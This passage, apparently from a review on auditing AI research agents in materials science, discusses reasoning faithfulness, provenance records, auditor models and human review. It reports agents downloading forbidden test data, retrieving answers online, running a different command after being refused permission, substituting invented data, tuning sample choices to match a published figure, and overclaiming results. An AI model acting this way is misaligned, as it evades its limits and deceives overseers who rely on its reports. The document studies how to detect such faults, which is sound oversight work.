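Other tests change the reasoning itself. Researchers can remove steps and check whether the answer stays the same, or insert an error and check whether the later text follows it. If the model reaches the same answer regardless, the written steps had little effect on it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* inserted errors and found that the role of the written reasoning depends on the task's difficulty. *Lie to Me* (2026) likewise describes faithfulness as depending jointly on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. The 20% figure therefore cannot be carried over to an agent planning a synthesis.

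The method of measurement also affects the results. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) compared agents' stated decisions with their actions. The rate of inconsistency differed by a factor of about ten depending on whether a program guessed the stated decision from the last matching phrase in the text or agents marked it with an explicit tag. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) reports a similar problem with the classifiers that judge faithfulness. A record should therefore have a separate field for the decision.

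With the tags in place, the agents generally did what they said they would. They erred earlier, when they drew the wrong conclusion from their own reasoning. A materials agent with this fault might list three failed bromides and then propose a fourth. A reader can catch this without knowing the model's internal computation.

A team can also test its own agent. In the lithium example, the team could replace the rationale with one claiming that larger ions block the path, then ask the model several times to complete the proposal. If the model still chooses bromine as often as before, the original rationale probably wasn't the reason for the choice.

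### Eight domains and 25,000 runs

A large study from April 2026 examined whether agents' written reasoning follows good scientific practice. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight domains:

- **Following a procedure:** molecular simulation, placing a molecule on a model surface, training a property predictor, and operating an atomic force microscope
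- **Planning:** working backwards from a target molecule to ingredients that a chemist can buy
- **Testing hypotheses:** identifying a molecule from its spectra, identifying metal ions in a solution, and working out the layout of a hidden circuit

The models tested were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, each with two scaffolds. In one, ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and tool requests in a single stream of text. The other uses the model provider's structured format for tool requests.

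The best agents came close to a perfect score on the guided simulation and surface tasks. On the broadest versions of the spectra and metal-ion tasks, even the best scored below 60%. A statistical analysis attributed 41.4% of the explained variation in success to the language model's reasoning ability and only 1.5% to the scaffold. Both scaffolds were simple, so a more elaborate one, such as PerovAgent's, might make more of a difference.

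The researchers studied the reasoning by turning 626 ReAct traces into graphs. A trace is the ordered record of an agent's messages, tool calls and results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the parts of each trace as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments, commitments or final answers. It then drew arrows between them, for example from a test to the evidence it produced, or from an old hypothesis to an updated one. Code then searched the graphs for patterns.

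The first column of figures gives the headline results, and the others give averages across domains for each model. All are percentages of traces.

| Pattern | Overall | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence collected but not used | 68 | 81 | 77 | 35 |
| Hypothesis stated but not tested | 53 | 48 | 44 | 72 |
| No belief ever updated | 71 | 57 | 78 | 82 |
| Refutation led to a revised belief | 26 | 41 | 21 | 13 |
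| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7 | 13 | 2 | 6 |

In one trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 thought an unknown molecule was an isopropyl ester, so it simulated the ester's spectrum. The simulation had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum had a signal from only three. The agent wrote that the molecule could not be an isopropyl ester, then blamed the simulation and submitted the same ester as its final answer.

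The researchers also inserted part of an earlier run into an agent's history before the agent started. On the spectra and metal-ion tasks, the first steps of a successful run helped little, but a nearly complete one raised the success rate sharply. The late steps of a failed run cut the success rate to 12% or less. An agent's history can therefore strongly affect what it does next. The inserted steps included tool results as well as reasoning, so the experiment does not show how much the written reasoning contributed.

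### What the percentages count

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the process these agents use to reach their results cannot justify the knowledge they produce. The traces contain real failures, but the percentages are easy to misread.

A run counts towards a pattern if its trace shows the pattern at least once, so longer runs have more chances to count. If each result had a 5% chance of going unused, a run with 10 results would have a 40% chance of containing at least one unused result, and a run with 20 would have a 64% chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed best but also had the highest rate of unused evidence, perhaps partly because it tended to make the most tool calls.

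The labelling rules also count every tool result as evidence, including a list of files that the agent had no reason to use. This may be why unused evidence was most common in the procedural domains (82%) and least common in the hypothesis-driven ones (60%).

Similarly, an agent whose first hypothesis is correct has nothing to revise. It is more informative to count the traces in which evidence contradicted a hypothesis and the agent neither updated it nor proposed an alternative. These made up 23% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traces, 24% of GPT-4o's and 8% of GPT-OSS-120B's.

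The labelling model was instructed to ignore implied steps and leave out anything uncertain. That is a sensible way to stop it from inventing reasoning, but it increases any figure that depends on a missing arrow. In one published example, GPT-4o was setting up a simulation of silicon and mistook a folder, /potentials/SW, for a file. A later run used /potentials/SW/Si.sw, a file inside that folder, so the agent had corrected its mistake. But the analysis classes the trace as having no belief updates because the agent never wrote a revised hypothesis.

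Whether this counts as an update depends on what the record is for. Anyone predicting the agent's next action should count it, because the agent's behaviour changed. But the record doesn't explain why it changed, either to a reader or to a later agent that receives only the written hypotheses. The 71% is best read as the share of traces with no written revision. The share in which the agent never changed its mind must be lower, but the study cannot show by how much.

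Three experts checked the labels on 25 traces. They agreed with each other 92.6% of the time and with the labelling model 95.7% of the time. This sounds reassuring, but they judged almost every label correct, so they would have agreed often by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two experts who each approved 96% of the labels at random would agree about 92% of the time. The experts' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.067, so they hardly agreed on which labels were wrong. The researchers prefer a correction that also allows for how rare the wrong labels were, which gives 0.853. The experts seem to have judged only the labels that the model produced, so their review would not reveal the arrows it had missed.

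The paper also gives inconsistent figures for how often refutation led a model to revise a belief. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figure is 41% of traces in the detailed results but 4% in the text introducing them. For GPT-4o, the two figures are 21% and 1%. The higher figures fit the overall result of 26%, but a recount from the published traces would be worthwhile.

The models are also old by the field's standards. The GPT-4o version dates from August 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025. Claude revised its beliefs after a refutation about twice as often as GPT-4o, so current models may do better still, but this is a guess based on only three models.

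In a closed loop, a score from a sound, independent evaluator supports a candidate even if the agent reasoned badly. Poor reasoning does more damage to a campaign's explanations and its choice of further tests.

### What cannot be recovered afterwards

If an agent's written reasons are unreliable, researchers might hope to infer its reasons from its actions. Kalinin, Slautin and colleagues (2026) tried something similar in *Beyond FAIR Data*, using the saved files of a scanning probe microscope, which examines a surface with a very fine tip. The archive covered 2023 to 2026 and held 118,298 records, of which 32,677 were images and the rest measurements at individual points.

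Gaps of an hour or more divided the archive into 1,223 sessions. For 39,704 measurements that people appeared to have controlled, code compared each with the one before and classified the change. A "retry", for example, was a repeat of the same image with different settings. Retries made up 18.8% of the measurements but took 31.8% of the measuring time.

Each retry suggests that the operator was unhappy with the previous image, but the files do not record what was wrong with it. A third of the time, the operator next moved to a different place on the sample. Kalinin and colleagues plausibly interpret this as giving up on the image, but the files cannot confirm it.

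Much of the context was also missing:

- Only about 20% of the records could be matched to a specific material.
- The files did not identify the tip. The researchers inferred changes of tip or calibration from jumps in the calibration values and found 360 distinct periods with one threshold and 489 with another.
- About half of the measuring time fell outside 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., but nothing showed whether a person, a script, an optimiser or an agent was in control.
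- Failed operations and unsaved adjustments had left no direct record.

These gaps can lead to false explanations. Most of an apparent link between temperature and the tip's vibration frequency disappeared once the researchers separated the data by how the microscope had been operating. An agent that reconstructed its reasons from such an archive could easily have given temperature as the cause of the frequency changes.

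Kalinin and colleagues conclude that the archive preserves actions and their outcomes but not the judgement that connects them. They deliberately used only the instrument's files, and laboratory notebooks might have supplied some of the missing reasons. Still, their result is a good reason to record decisions as they happen. For each decision an agent makes, they would save the goal, the evidence, the options considered, the expected value or uncertainty, the action taken, any human override and the outcome. They recommend a less detailed record for people, who cannot be expected to explain every adjustment they make.

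### What a usable record contains

The entry below is invented and continues the lithium example. The score is the migration barrier, the energy a lithium ion needs to hop from one position to the next, so a lower score is better.

| Field | Entry | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | No. 41, Li₃YBr₆, with its structure file | Find the exact structure |
| Parent | No. 27, Li₃YCl₆, all chlorine replaced by bromine | Trace inherited features and errors |
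| Predicted result | Barrier at least 0.03 eV below the parent's | Mark the prediction right or wrong |
| Rationale | Larger bromide ions widen the lithium path | Design a test of the reason |
| Evaluator version | Potential M, version 2.1 | Find affected candidates if M has a fault |
| Settings | Five starting arrangements, same force limit for all | Repeat the calculation |
| Raw output | 0.29, 0.31, 0.30 and 0.34 eV (parent's average: 0.36) | Recalculate the score |
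| Failures | Fifth arrangement did not settle | Check whether leaving it out biased the average |
| Decision | Use as a parent in round 9 | Compare the decision with the evidence |
| Human changes | Researcher relaxed the stability limit before round 8 | Separate the agent's choices from a person's |

The average barrier is 0.31 eV, which is 0.05 eV below the parent's, so the prediction was correct. The software should lock and date the prediction and rationale before it runs the evaluator. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the agent wrote them before or after seeing the score. Any later explanation needs its own dated entry.

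The record should also include the exact prompt behind each decision, because it limits what information the agent could have used. In the microscope campaign described in *Hierarchical automation of scanning probe microscopy through agentic orchestration and algorithmic control* (2026), the model that decided whether to continue received a text summary but no images. The summary indicated, among other things, that new measurements were becoming more like earlier ones. The novelty score had fallen from 0.41 for the first three measurements to 0.12 for the last three. The agent stopped after 13 measurements, well before its limit of 25 decisions. A reader can check that decision against the summary and reject any explanation that relies on details visible only in the images.

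When the model provider makes the reasoning text available, both that text and the final answer are worth saving. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines how the two diverge in open-weight models.

Some relevant facts may be missing from the software. *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy* (2026) describes an agent that could not find a clean area of the sample to image. Someone had to turn the sample holder by hand to reach a fresh area. The tip may already have been close to the required condition, so a record that listed only a failed tip would have been misleading. In such cases, the agent should be able to enter "unknown" as the cause.

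### Run logs and records of claims

Most agent software keeps a run log, a list of model calls, tool calls and errors in the order they happened. *GH-AWTrace* (2026) is a collection of such logs from programming agents. One log clearly shows an agent being refused permission to run a command and then succeeding with a different command. But the example logs lack the full prompts, and *GH-AWTrace* warns against treating the logs as the model's private reasoning.

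A run log is much less useful for checking a conclusion. In *Atlas* (2026), a researcher accidentally discovers that an agent has set a sample size of 20 instead of 2,000. A complete log of the agent's code would have contained that number, but someone would still have had to notice it among everything else. The researchers in the study said they delegated more work when they could see the agent's decisions.

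Yin and colleagues propose organising the record around artifacts, meaning anything the agent produces or uses, such as a candidate, a dataset or a draft. Each version of an artifact gets a permanent identifier. A claim is also an artifact, with links to the exact values meant to support it. In one example, a draft gives a result as 87.4, but the value in the cited table is 84.7. A checking program can follow the link, compare the numbers and mark the claim as failed. If there were only a run log, a person would first have to find the right table.

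One scheme records where a claim came from separately from what supports it. For example, a sentence may come from an earlier draft whose data don't support it. Applied to A-Lab, the scheme would have linked a claim that a material was new to the sample, its diffraction pattern and the rule for deciding what counted as new. Readers would have seen from the start that "new" meant new to the prediction platform.

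Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, make a similar argument about agents that write research reports. They describe an automated project that aimed to reduce the computation needed to train a neural network without losing accuracy. Both accuracy and computation increased, but the final paper still claimed better efficiency. They propose judging a record by how many claims link to evidence, whether that evidence supports them, whether conflicts are visible, and how much effort a check takes.

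Software separate from the agent can keep the record. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), an open-source research assistant, uses such software to track which files change at each step. If the software cannot determine which step changed a file, it marks the link between them as uncertain. Each entry in the assistant's notebook also depends on a code calculated from the previous entry, so editing an old entry would break the chain. This guards against tampering, but an entry could still have been wrong when the software wrote it.

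Linked records take more work to build, and Yin and colleagues have not yet shown that these records save reviewers time. They suggest testing this by giving reviewers the same reports with and without the links. *K-Dense BYOK* also cites a survey that found no shared standard for what an agent's record should contain.

### An audit of 706 claim records

In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how often readers could trace claims. They built XCIENTIST, a system that links papers, ideas, code, experiments and conclusions, and compared it with three other research agents. All four worked on the same computing problems: memory for language-model agents, traffic forecasting, and neural networks that solve heat equations.

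The audit looked for claim drift, a mismatch between a claim and its supposed support. It checked whether cited papers supported the idea, whether the code matched the described method, and whether the experiments supported the conclusion. For example, XCIENTIST's first traffic model was supposed to add corrections to an existing forecaster but replaced it, so reporting the model's score as a test of the corrections would have been claim drift.

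A language model judged each claim as supported, drifted or unverifiable. The audit's claim drift rate is

(drifted + unverifiable) / all claims checked.

The rate's name is misleading, because a claim with missing files raises the rate even if the claim is true. XCIENTIST's rate ranged from 3.6% to 16.7% across the nine combinations of problem and type of check, and it was lower than those of all three other systems in every combination. The other systems' rates ranged from 10% to 100%.

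The table adds up the published counts. A claim that needed more than one type of check counts more than once. The last column includes the mismatches GPT-6 Astra found when it searched, with web access, for more evidence on the unverifiable claims.

| System | Checks | Drifted | Unverifiable | Claim drift rate | Drifted after wider search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 | 26 | 8.0% | 4 |
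| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 | 56 | 51.4% | 9 |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 | 65 | 64.0% | 16 |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 122 | 7 | 51 | 47.5% | 23 |

At first, XCIENTIST and EvoScientist had almost the same share of confirmed mismatches, just under 1%. The large difference in their drift rates came from missing evidence. After the wider search, the share rose to 1.1% for XCIENTIST and 8.1% for EvoScientist. Among the other three systems' 172 unverifiable records, 34 turned out to be mismatches and 113 to be supported. A missing record is therefore a good reason to look further, but weak evidence that a claim is false.

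People reviewed 20 of the judge's labels and changed six, all to "supported". In five of those six cases, they had found files that the automated audit lacked.

The comparison also favours XCIENTIST in some ways. Its developers designed the audit, which looks for the kinds of links that XCIENTIST was built to save. The audit also judged each system on its own claims, and some systems may have made claims that were easier to check. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which part of XCIENTIST accounts for the difference in results.

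The wider search worked because the missing files still existed somewhere. A materials laboratory may lose data permanently, for example if nobody saves the pattern from a failed measurement and the sample then reacts with air.

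## What a supervising model can check

A single report from a long campaign can rest on tens of thousands of lines of code and logs, so some groups use a supervising model to read them. This is a second model that checks the agent's actions, results or claims, like the judge in Wang and colleagues' audit. How far to trust it depends on the kind of check and on which records it can open.

### Four kinds of check

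The checks below run from the one that needs the least information to the one that needs the most.

| Check | What it needs | A fault it can catch | Who should do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules for units, limits and duplicates | The candidate or claim itself | An energy in meV entered as eV | Ordinary code |
| Recalculation of reported numbers | The raw outputs and the formula | An average that leaves out a failed run | Code, once someone has found the right files |
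| Comparison of claims with files | The full record | "Five repeats" where the log has three | A model that cites the file and line |
| Judgement of the method | The record and knowledge of the field | A test that would succeed even if the claim were false | An expert, with a model's help |

Ordinary code is better than a model whenever someone can write the rule down in advance, because code applies the rule to every candidate and gives the same answer each time. A language model with the position bias that Demir and colleagues measured could miss many repeats in a long list.

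Comparing a reported score with the highest score the data allow can expose a serious fault. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) gave two automated research systems a classification task and secretly made 20% or 30% of the test labels wrong. Even a perfect classifier should then score only about 80% or 70%. One of the systems, The AI Scientist v2, reported 100% in three of its 20 runs. A single line of code could flag those results, but explaining them required further investigation. The system had sometimes replaced the supplied data with a smaller or invented set, and its papers did not always disclose this.

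Code should also do the recalculation. In the invented lithium record, a script can average the four barriers and confirm the reported 0.31 eV. A model can find the files and write the script, as long as the script does the arithmetic.

A model is more useful for checking a claim made in words, such as "We tested the potential on alloys it had not seen", which does not correspond to any one number. The model can find the code that splits the data into training and test sets, check whether any alloy appears in both, and cite the lines it relied on. Code can then confirm that those lines exist. Some developers link claims to evidence while the research is under way. Google's *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026) is a prototype that assembles a chain of evidence for its claims and comes with an automated audit for AI-generated papers.

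The hardest check is whether the method tests the claim at all. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, warn that agents can quickly produce many plausible analyses and keep the ones that favour a positive result. Every number in the chosen analysis may still match its file. As the title suggests, they want agents to run experiments that try to disprove a claim, which is more demanding than checking the existing evidence.

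### What a paper leaves out

Luo and colleagues also tested whether a language model could detect four faults in the work of automated research systems. The work was in machine learning, but materials campaigns can have similar faults. For example, reporting only the best of several repeat samples is selective reporting.

For each fault, the researchers assembled 100 projects that had it and 100 that didn't. Test-data leaks and misused metrics were rare or absent in the original projects, so the researchers inserted some by hand. The auditor was Gemini 2.5 Flash, with instructions describing the fault to look for. It received either the finished paper alone or the paper with the logs and code. "Caught" is the percentage of projects with the fault that it flagged, and "false alarms" is the percentage of projects without the fault that it flagged.

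| Fault | Caught, paper alone | False alarms, paper alone | Caught, full record | False alarms, full record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | 67 | 52 | 87 | 42 |
| Leaking test data into training | 47 | 56 | 83 | 22 |
| Misusing a metric | 42 | 44 | 76 | 29 |
| Reporting only the best test result | 32 | 25 | 67 | 27 |
| All four | 47 | 44 | 78 | 30 |

When the auditor saw only the paper, it flagged sound projects almost as often as faulty ones, so its verdicts were nearly useless. Seeing the full record made it clearly useful, although it still flagged three in ten sound projects. The full record also more than doubled its detection of selective reporting, because the unreported runs appear only in the logs.

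The experiment does not show whether the logs or the code helped more, since the auditor received both together. It may also overstate how well an auditor would do in practice, because the researchers altered the logs to match the leaks they had inserted, whereas a real fault may not appear in them. A current model might do better than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which dates from 2025.

### Fifty claims, half of them false

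*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system whose records are meant for auditing. DiscoveryAgent works in rounds that each test one hypothesis. It saves the state of its agents after every query and keeps all versions of its code, so an auditor can reconstruct what information and files the agents had at any step. A separate coding agent audits these records, which it can search and read but not change.

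To test the auditing, Queen and colleagues used reports on an astronomy task, in which a program classifies stars by how their brightness varies. They compared three systems: DiscoveryAgent, another autonomous research system called Kosmos, and a general coding agent running in a loop. They extracted 50 claims from each system's report and corrupted 25 of them, then repeated this with four more random selections of 25. There were eight kinds of corruption:

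- altering a number
- altering a sample size
- inflating the size of an effect
- misstating statistical significance
- misdescribing the method
- misdescribing the validation
- removing a stated limitation
- reframing a finding

The auditor received the 50 claims and the records of the system that had made them. DiscoveryAgent's records were organised by round and query. Kosmos's records were 50 bundles of notebooks, transcripts and output files, and the coding agent's were one large folder of logs, code, data and figures. The auditor had no internet access and labelled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain. Only "misrepresented" counted as a detection.

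The strongest auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had an average F1 of 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's records and scored lower with those of Kosmos and the coding agent. Two other versions of GPT-5.6 came close to Sol on DiscoveryAgent's records but fell further behind on the others. When Sol had only the report, its F1 was 0.268 for DiscoveryAgent, 0.135 for Kosmos and 0.315 for the coding agent.

F1, the same score as in the MLIP tests, combines missed errors and false alarms, but with 25 false claims out of 50 it still limits how many there can be of each. In terms of counts, it is

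F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + missed + false alarms).

An F1 of 0.965 means about two mistakes per 50 claims. If the auditor caught all 25 false claims, it raised about 1.8 false alarms on average, or 7% of the true claims. If it raised no false alarms, it missed about 1.7 false claims. At the other extreme, an F1 of 0.315 means the auditor caught at most nine of the 25 false claims, however many true claims it wrongly flagged.

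The auditors' misses show why the organisation of the records matters. One corruption in the Kosmos report changed the reported share of stars with data in a certain colour band from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six auditors caught it, because the obvious summary only pointed to the file with the true value. In the coding agent's report, the corruption removed a warning that the agent had used the same data both to choose its model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed the removal. The evidence was still in the folder, but it was spread over several experiments.

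These results measure whether a claim matches the record. The corruptions changed only the claims, so the record always held the right answer. If DiscoveryAgent had analysed the data wrongly and reported the result faithfully, the claim would have matched the record. The comparison between systems is also imperfect because each made different claims. When Queen and colleagues adjusted for the difficulty of each corruption, as rated by other models, DiscoveryAgent's records still had an advantage.

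### Eight reviewers and 36 planted errors

Queen and colleagues then tested whether an audit agent helps people find errors. They generated a paper from one of DiscoveryAgent's protein studies, planted 36 errors in it, and gave eight machine-learning researchers an hour each to find them. Four had the paper and code but could not use AI tools. The other four also had the full record and an audit agent.

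| | Paper and code | With records and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Findings per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The group helped by the audit agent did far better, although eight people are too few for a precise estimate. Only one group had the full record, so the groups differed in more than the agent's help. Even with that help, each person found only about a tenth of the planted errors. The helped group's 19 findings that matched no planted error could be false alarms or real faults.

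The audit agent raised at least one false alarm. It reported a numerical error, and the participant objected, pointing to evidence in a figure. The agent then withdrew the claim because the two numbers measured different things.

### Forbidden data

The audits also uncovered a real violation in a protein study, where DiscoveryAgent had to predict how mutations affect a protein's function. It downloaded the test data even though its instructions prohibited this. An audit agent noticed that a model was using stored predictions, traced them to the download and identified the round when it happened.

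Queen and colleagues reran the study from the state saved at the end of round 5. They blocked the web addresses of known test results and tightened the limits on which files the agent could reach. Later audits found no further access. On the same task, Kosmos had retrieved the correct answers and scores from the internet, so the researchers excluded it from the comparison.

The audit agent helped establish what had happened, but ordinary code is the better way to prevent it. A written instruction had already failed. Code that blocks a list of known addresses works every time, though only for those addresses. A materials team has the same problem if its agent is supposed to predict a crystal's energy but can look up the answer in the Materials Project.

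Another audit exposed a faulty method. In a genetics study, DiscoveryAgent had to identify families of related genes, and it grouped them by the first letters of their names. All genes beginning with "CD" became one family, although many are unrelated. The conclusion would be unsound even if every number in the report matched its file.

### Rerunning published materials findings

A supervisor can also check a finding by reproducing it. This is harder than recalculating an average, because the published description often leaves out settings that experts take for granted. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents reproduce findings using AutoMat, a benchmark of 85 claims from 10 papers. The claims cover DFT, simulations of moving atoms, defects in metals and machine learning.

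Each agent received a claim, the paper and, for some claims, the original code or data. It could run calculations for up to 72 hours. A model grader then compared the attempt with an expert-written procedure that the agent had not seen, and scored it from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 counted as a success.

Success rates ranged from 23% for GPT-5.4 to 53% for Claude Opus 4.6. When agents had to work out the procedure from the paper, nearly all of them except Opus failed. When they had the necessary code, models or data, they succeeded 37% to 71% of the time. For claims that came with finished simulation outputs, which the agents only had to interpret, the rates were still only 36% to 45%.

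The table gives the percentage of runs with each kind of failure. A run can have several.

| Failure | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6, fixed workflow | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out necessary steps | 47 | 52 | 59 | 41 | 66 |
| Used a different method | 19 | 31 | 29 | 32 | 20 |
| Could not set up or finish the run | 14 | 29 | 40 | 26 | 16 |
| Claimed success without good grounds | 9 | 20 | 11 | 21 | 7 |
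| Used the paper's answer to obtain the answer | 7 | 9 | 5 | 22 | 6 |
| Oversimplified the training | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 5 |

The grader that assigned these labels agreed only moderately with experts, so small differences mean little. The most common failure by far was an incomplete procedure. For example, one claim concerned bromide ions moving through CsPbBr₃, the same material as PerovAgent's nanocrystals. The agent correctly noticed that the supplied input files described a missing bromide ion, whereas the claim was about an extra one. It could have built the right structure from the paper, but it gave up after less than nine minutes.

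The fixed workflow made Sonnet plan before it could change any files and used ordinary code to run the steps in order. This roughly halved the number of runs with unjustified claims of success, but more runs broke down, and overall performance did not improve.

These results mean that a failed reproduction is weak evidence against a claim. Huang and colleagues chose claims that experts considered reproducible. A supervisor that rejected every claim it couldn't reproduce would have wrongly rejected 47% of these claims using the best agent and 77% using the worst. AutoMat does not test whether agents appear to confirm false claims.

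Reading the files does not replace running them. In a separate test, Opus 4.6 could inspect the paper and files but not run anything. The grader gave it 4.88 out of 5 for understanding the claims, but for 28 of the 85 claims it understood the claim well and specified the method and settings poorly. A supervising model could therefore explain convincingly how to check a result without being able to check it.

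### The right number on the wrong alloys

One of AutoMat's successes is more worrying than its failures. It involved a claim about a neural network that predicts which crystal phases form in alloys of several high-melting metals. According to the paper, the network's accuracy was about 0.89 on test samples with a temperature T between 1,250 and 1,450. A prediction counted as correct only if all eight phase fractions were within 0.07 of the true values.

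The data stored the temperature as the last of the network's inputs, on a scale where

T = 850 + 1,041x.

The right samples were therefore those with x between (1,250 − 850)/1,041 ≈ 0.384 and (1,450 − 850)/1,041 ≈ 0.576. The agent did not know this, so it searched the 35 inputs for one that looked like a temperature and picked the wrong one. It then tried several ranges and kept the combination whose accuracy, 0.8894, was closest to the published figure.

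The match between the two numbers is almost no evidence for the claim, because the agent chose the samples to make them match. The network might perform much worse in the real temperature range. A supervisor that only compared the numbers would have found no problem.

The model grader marked the run down for the problem, giving it 3 out of 5 for following the method and 2 for scientific rigour. But it gave 5 for the accuracy of the result and 4 overall, so the run counted as a success. It would help to require a minimum grade for method before a run can pass, and to hide the published number from the agent until its analysis is final.

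### How well the grader agreed with experts

Huang and colleagues compared the grader with experts, who did not see the model's grades, on 40 runs. The model and the experts gave the same grade in 31 runs, and their weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that gives large disagreements more weight, was 0.69. Kappa was 0.83 for interpreting finished outputs but 0.59 for reproductions from the paper, where experts tended to give more credit for partial progress than the model did.

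Agreement was better on whether a run passed, which is the question that matters most. The experts passed 15 runs and failed 25. The grader passed 13 of the 15 and none of the 25. With only 25 failed runs, the true rate of wrongful passes could be as high as about 11%. The experts had also written the studies in question, so they knew the methods best, but an outsider might have judged some runs differently.

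### When the checker shares the agent's mistakes

A supervising model is most useful when its mistakes differ from the agent's. If both were trained on the same texts, they may make the same mistakes about which compounds are stable, and the supervisor will then approve the agent's errors. Adding more copies of a model has limited value for the same reason. In MASTER, a third agent that chose between the proposals of two identical agents did no better than a single agent.

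The effect of shared mistakes is easy to calculate. Suppose two auditors each miss a fraction m of the false claims, and the correlation between their misses is ρ. The fraction that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m).

If each auditor misses 20% of false claims (m = 0.2), two auditors whose misses are independent would together miss 4%, or 2 out of 50. If their misses had a correlation of 0.5, they would miss 12%, or 6 out of 50. With a correlation of 1, they would miss 20%, or 10 out of 50, and the second auditor would add nothing.

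Queen and colleagues sensibly guarded against this by using GPT models as auditors, since Claude models had inserted the corruptions. But they tested only GPT auditors, so their results can't show how much using a different model family helped. Neither their study nor AutoMat measured how often two language models make the same mistake about a claim. The best evidence of shared errors in materials science is about potentials rather than language models. Eight potentials shared errors in Hart and Pursley's tests.

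Different models can still miss the same error if they rely on the same evaluator. If an agent proposes a crystal because a machine-learned interatomic potential (MLIP) gives it a low energy, a supervisor that reruns the same MLIP will get the same low energy. This confirms only that the agent copied the number correctly.

A supervisor can also rely on a score that it should ignore. Both research systems that Luo and colleagues studied use a language model to choose the most promising of several experiments. The model should base its choice on the training and validation results and leave the test score for the final evaluation. The researchers took sets of five experiments whose scores all gave the same ranking. They then reversed only the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test score.

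With the original scores, The AI Scientist v2 chose the best experiment 82% of the time and never chose the worst. After the reversal, it chose the former best 31.5% of the time and the former worst 49% of the time. The other system, Agent Laboratory, changed less, choosing the worst 1% of the time before the reversal and 10% after. A test score that has influenced the choice is no longer held out, although some caution about a low test score is reasonable because it can be a sign of overfitting.

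In a materials loop, the supervisor should judge the method before it sees the score, and any recalculation should use a held-out evaluator. A team can also measure the models' shared blind spots by planting known errors in a record and comparing which ones each model misses.

### From flags to human review

Most claims in a reasonably good record are true, so an auditor's flags are less reliable than its accuracy suggests. Suppose 50 of a record's 1,000 claims are false, and an auditor catches 80% of the false claims but wrongly flags 10% of the true ones. It flags 40 false claims and 95 true ones, so only about 30% of its flags are correct.

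| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| True claims | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The auditor classifies 895 of the 1,000 claims correctly, but only 40 of its 135 flags (30%) mark real errors. True claims outnumber false ones 19 to 1, so even a low false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than detections.

In the published tests, half of the projects or claims were faulty, which makes flags look more reliable than they would be here. If auditors with the overall rates that Luo and colleagues measured checked this record, the results would be:

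| Auditor | False claims caught | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Luo and colleagues, paper alone | 24 | 421 | 5% |
| Luo and colleagues, full record | 39 | 285 | 12% |

When an auditor sees only the paper, the claims it flags are no more likely to be false than claims picked at random, 5% of which are false. Even the best auditor of DiscoveryAgent's records could raise up to 69 false alarms here, if all its mistakes were false alarms.

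Flags can still save reviewers a lot of time. At 15 minutes per claim, reviewing only the 135 flagged claims would take about 34 hours, compared with 250 hours for all 1,000. If the reviewers judged every flag correctly and removed the 40 false claims, the share of false claims in the record would fall from 5% to about 1%.

Reviewers make mistakes too. *DeepFact* (2026) tested specialists with doctoral-level training on checkable claims from AI-generated research reports, and without assistance they were right 60.8% of the time. With that accuracy on both kinds of flag, reviewers would confirm 24 of the 40 real errors and wrongly reject 37 of the 95 true claims. They would probably do better if each flag came with the exact file and line that contradicts the claim.

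Reducing false alarms helps reviewers more than catching the last few errors does. If the auditor caught all 50 false claims but still flagged 10% of the true ones, only 34% of its flags would be right. If it still caught 40 but flagged 2% of the true ones, 68% would be right. Adding a second, independent auditor and reviewing everything that either one flags would raise the number of false alarms from 95 to about 180.

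The ten missed errors are among the 865 unflagged claims, which nobody has a reason to open. A random sample of 100 of these claims has a 71% chance of including at least one of the errors, so reviewing some of them is also worthwhile. Planted errors give a better estimate of the catch rate. If an auditor catches 40 of 50 planted errors, its true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 67% and 89%. Queen and colleagues' eight kinds of corruption are a good starting list, but a team should also plant faults in the analysis, such as a wrong temperature range, because comparing claims with files would not catch them.

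## What human supervisors approve, review and stop

An auditor can correct a false claim after a campaign ends, but nobody can recover a sample the agent has used up or undo a dangerous reaction. People therefore need to make some decisions before the agent acts. The protection this gives depends on which decisions they make themselves and whether they have the time and knowledge to make them well.

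### Where a person can act

| Decision point | What the person decides | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and objective | Whether a better score would mean a better material | PerovAgent's score kept rewarding stronger binding, which may make nanocrystals dimmer |
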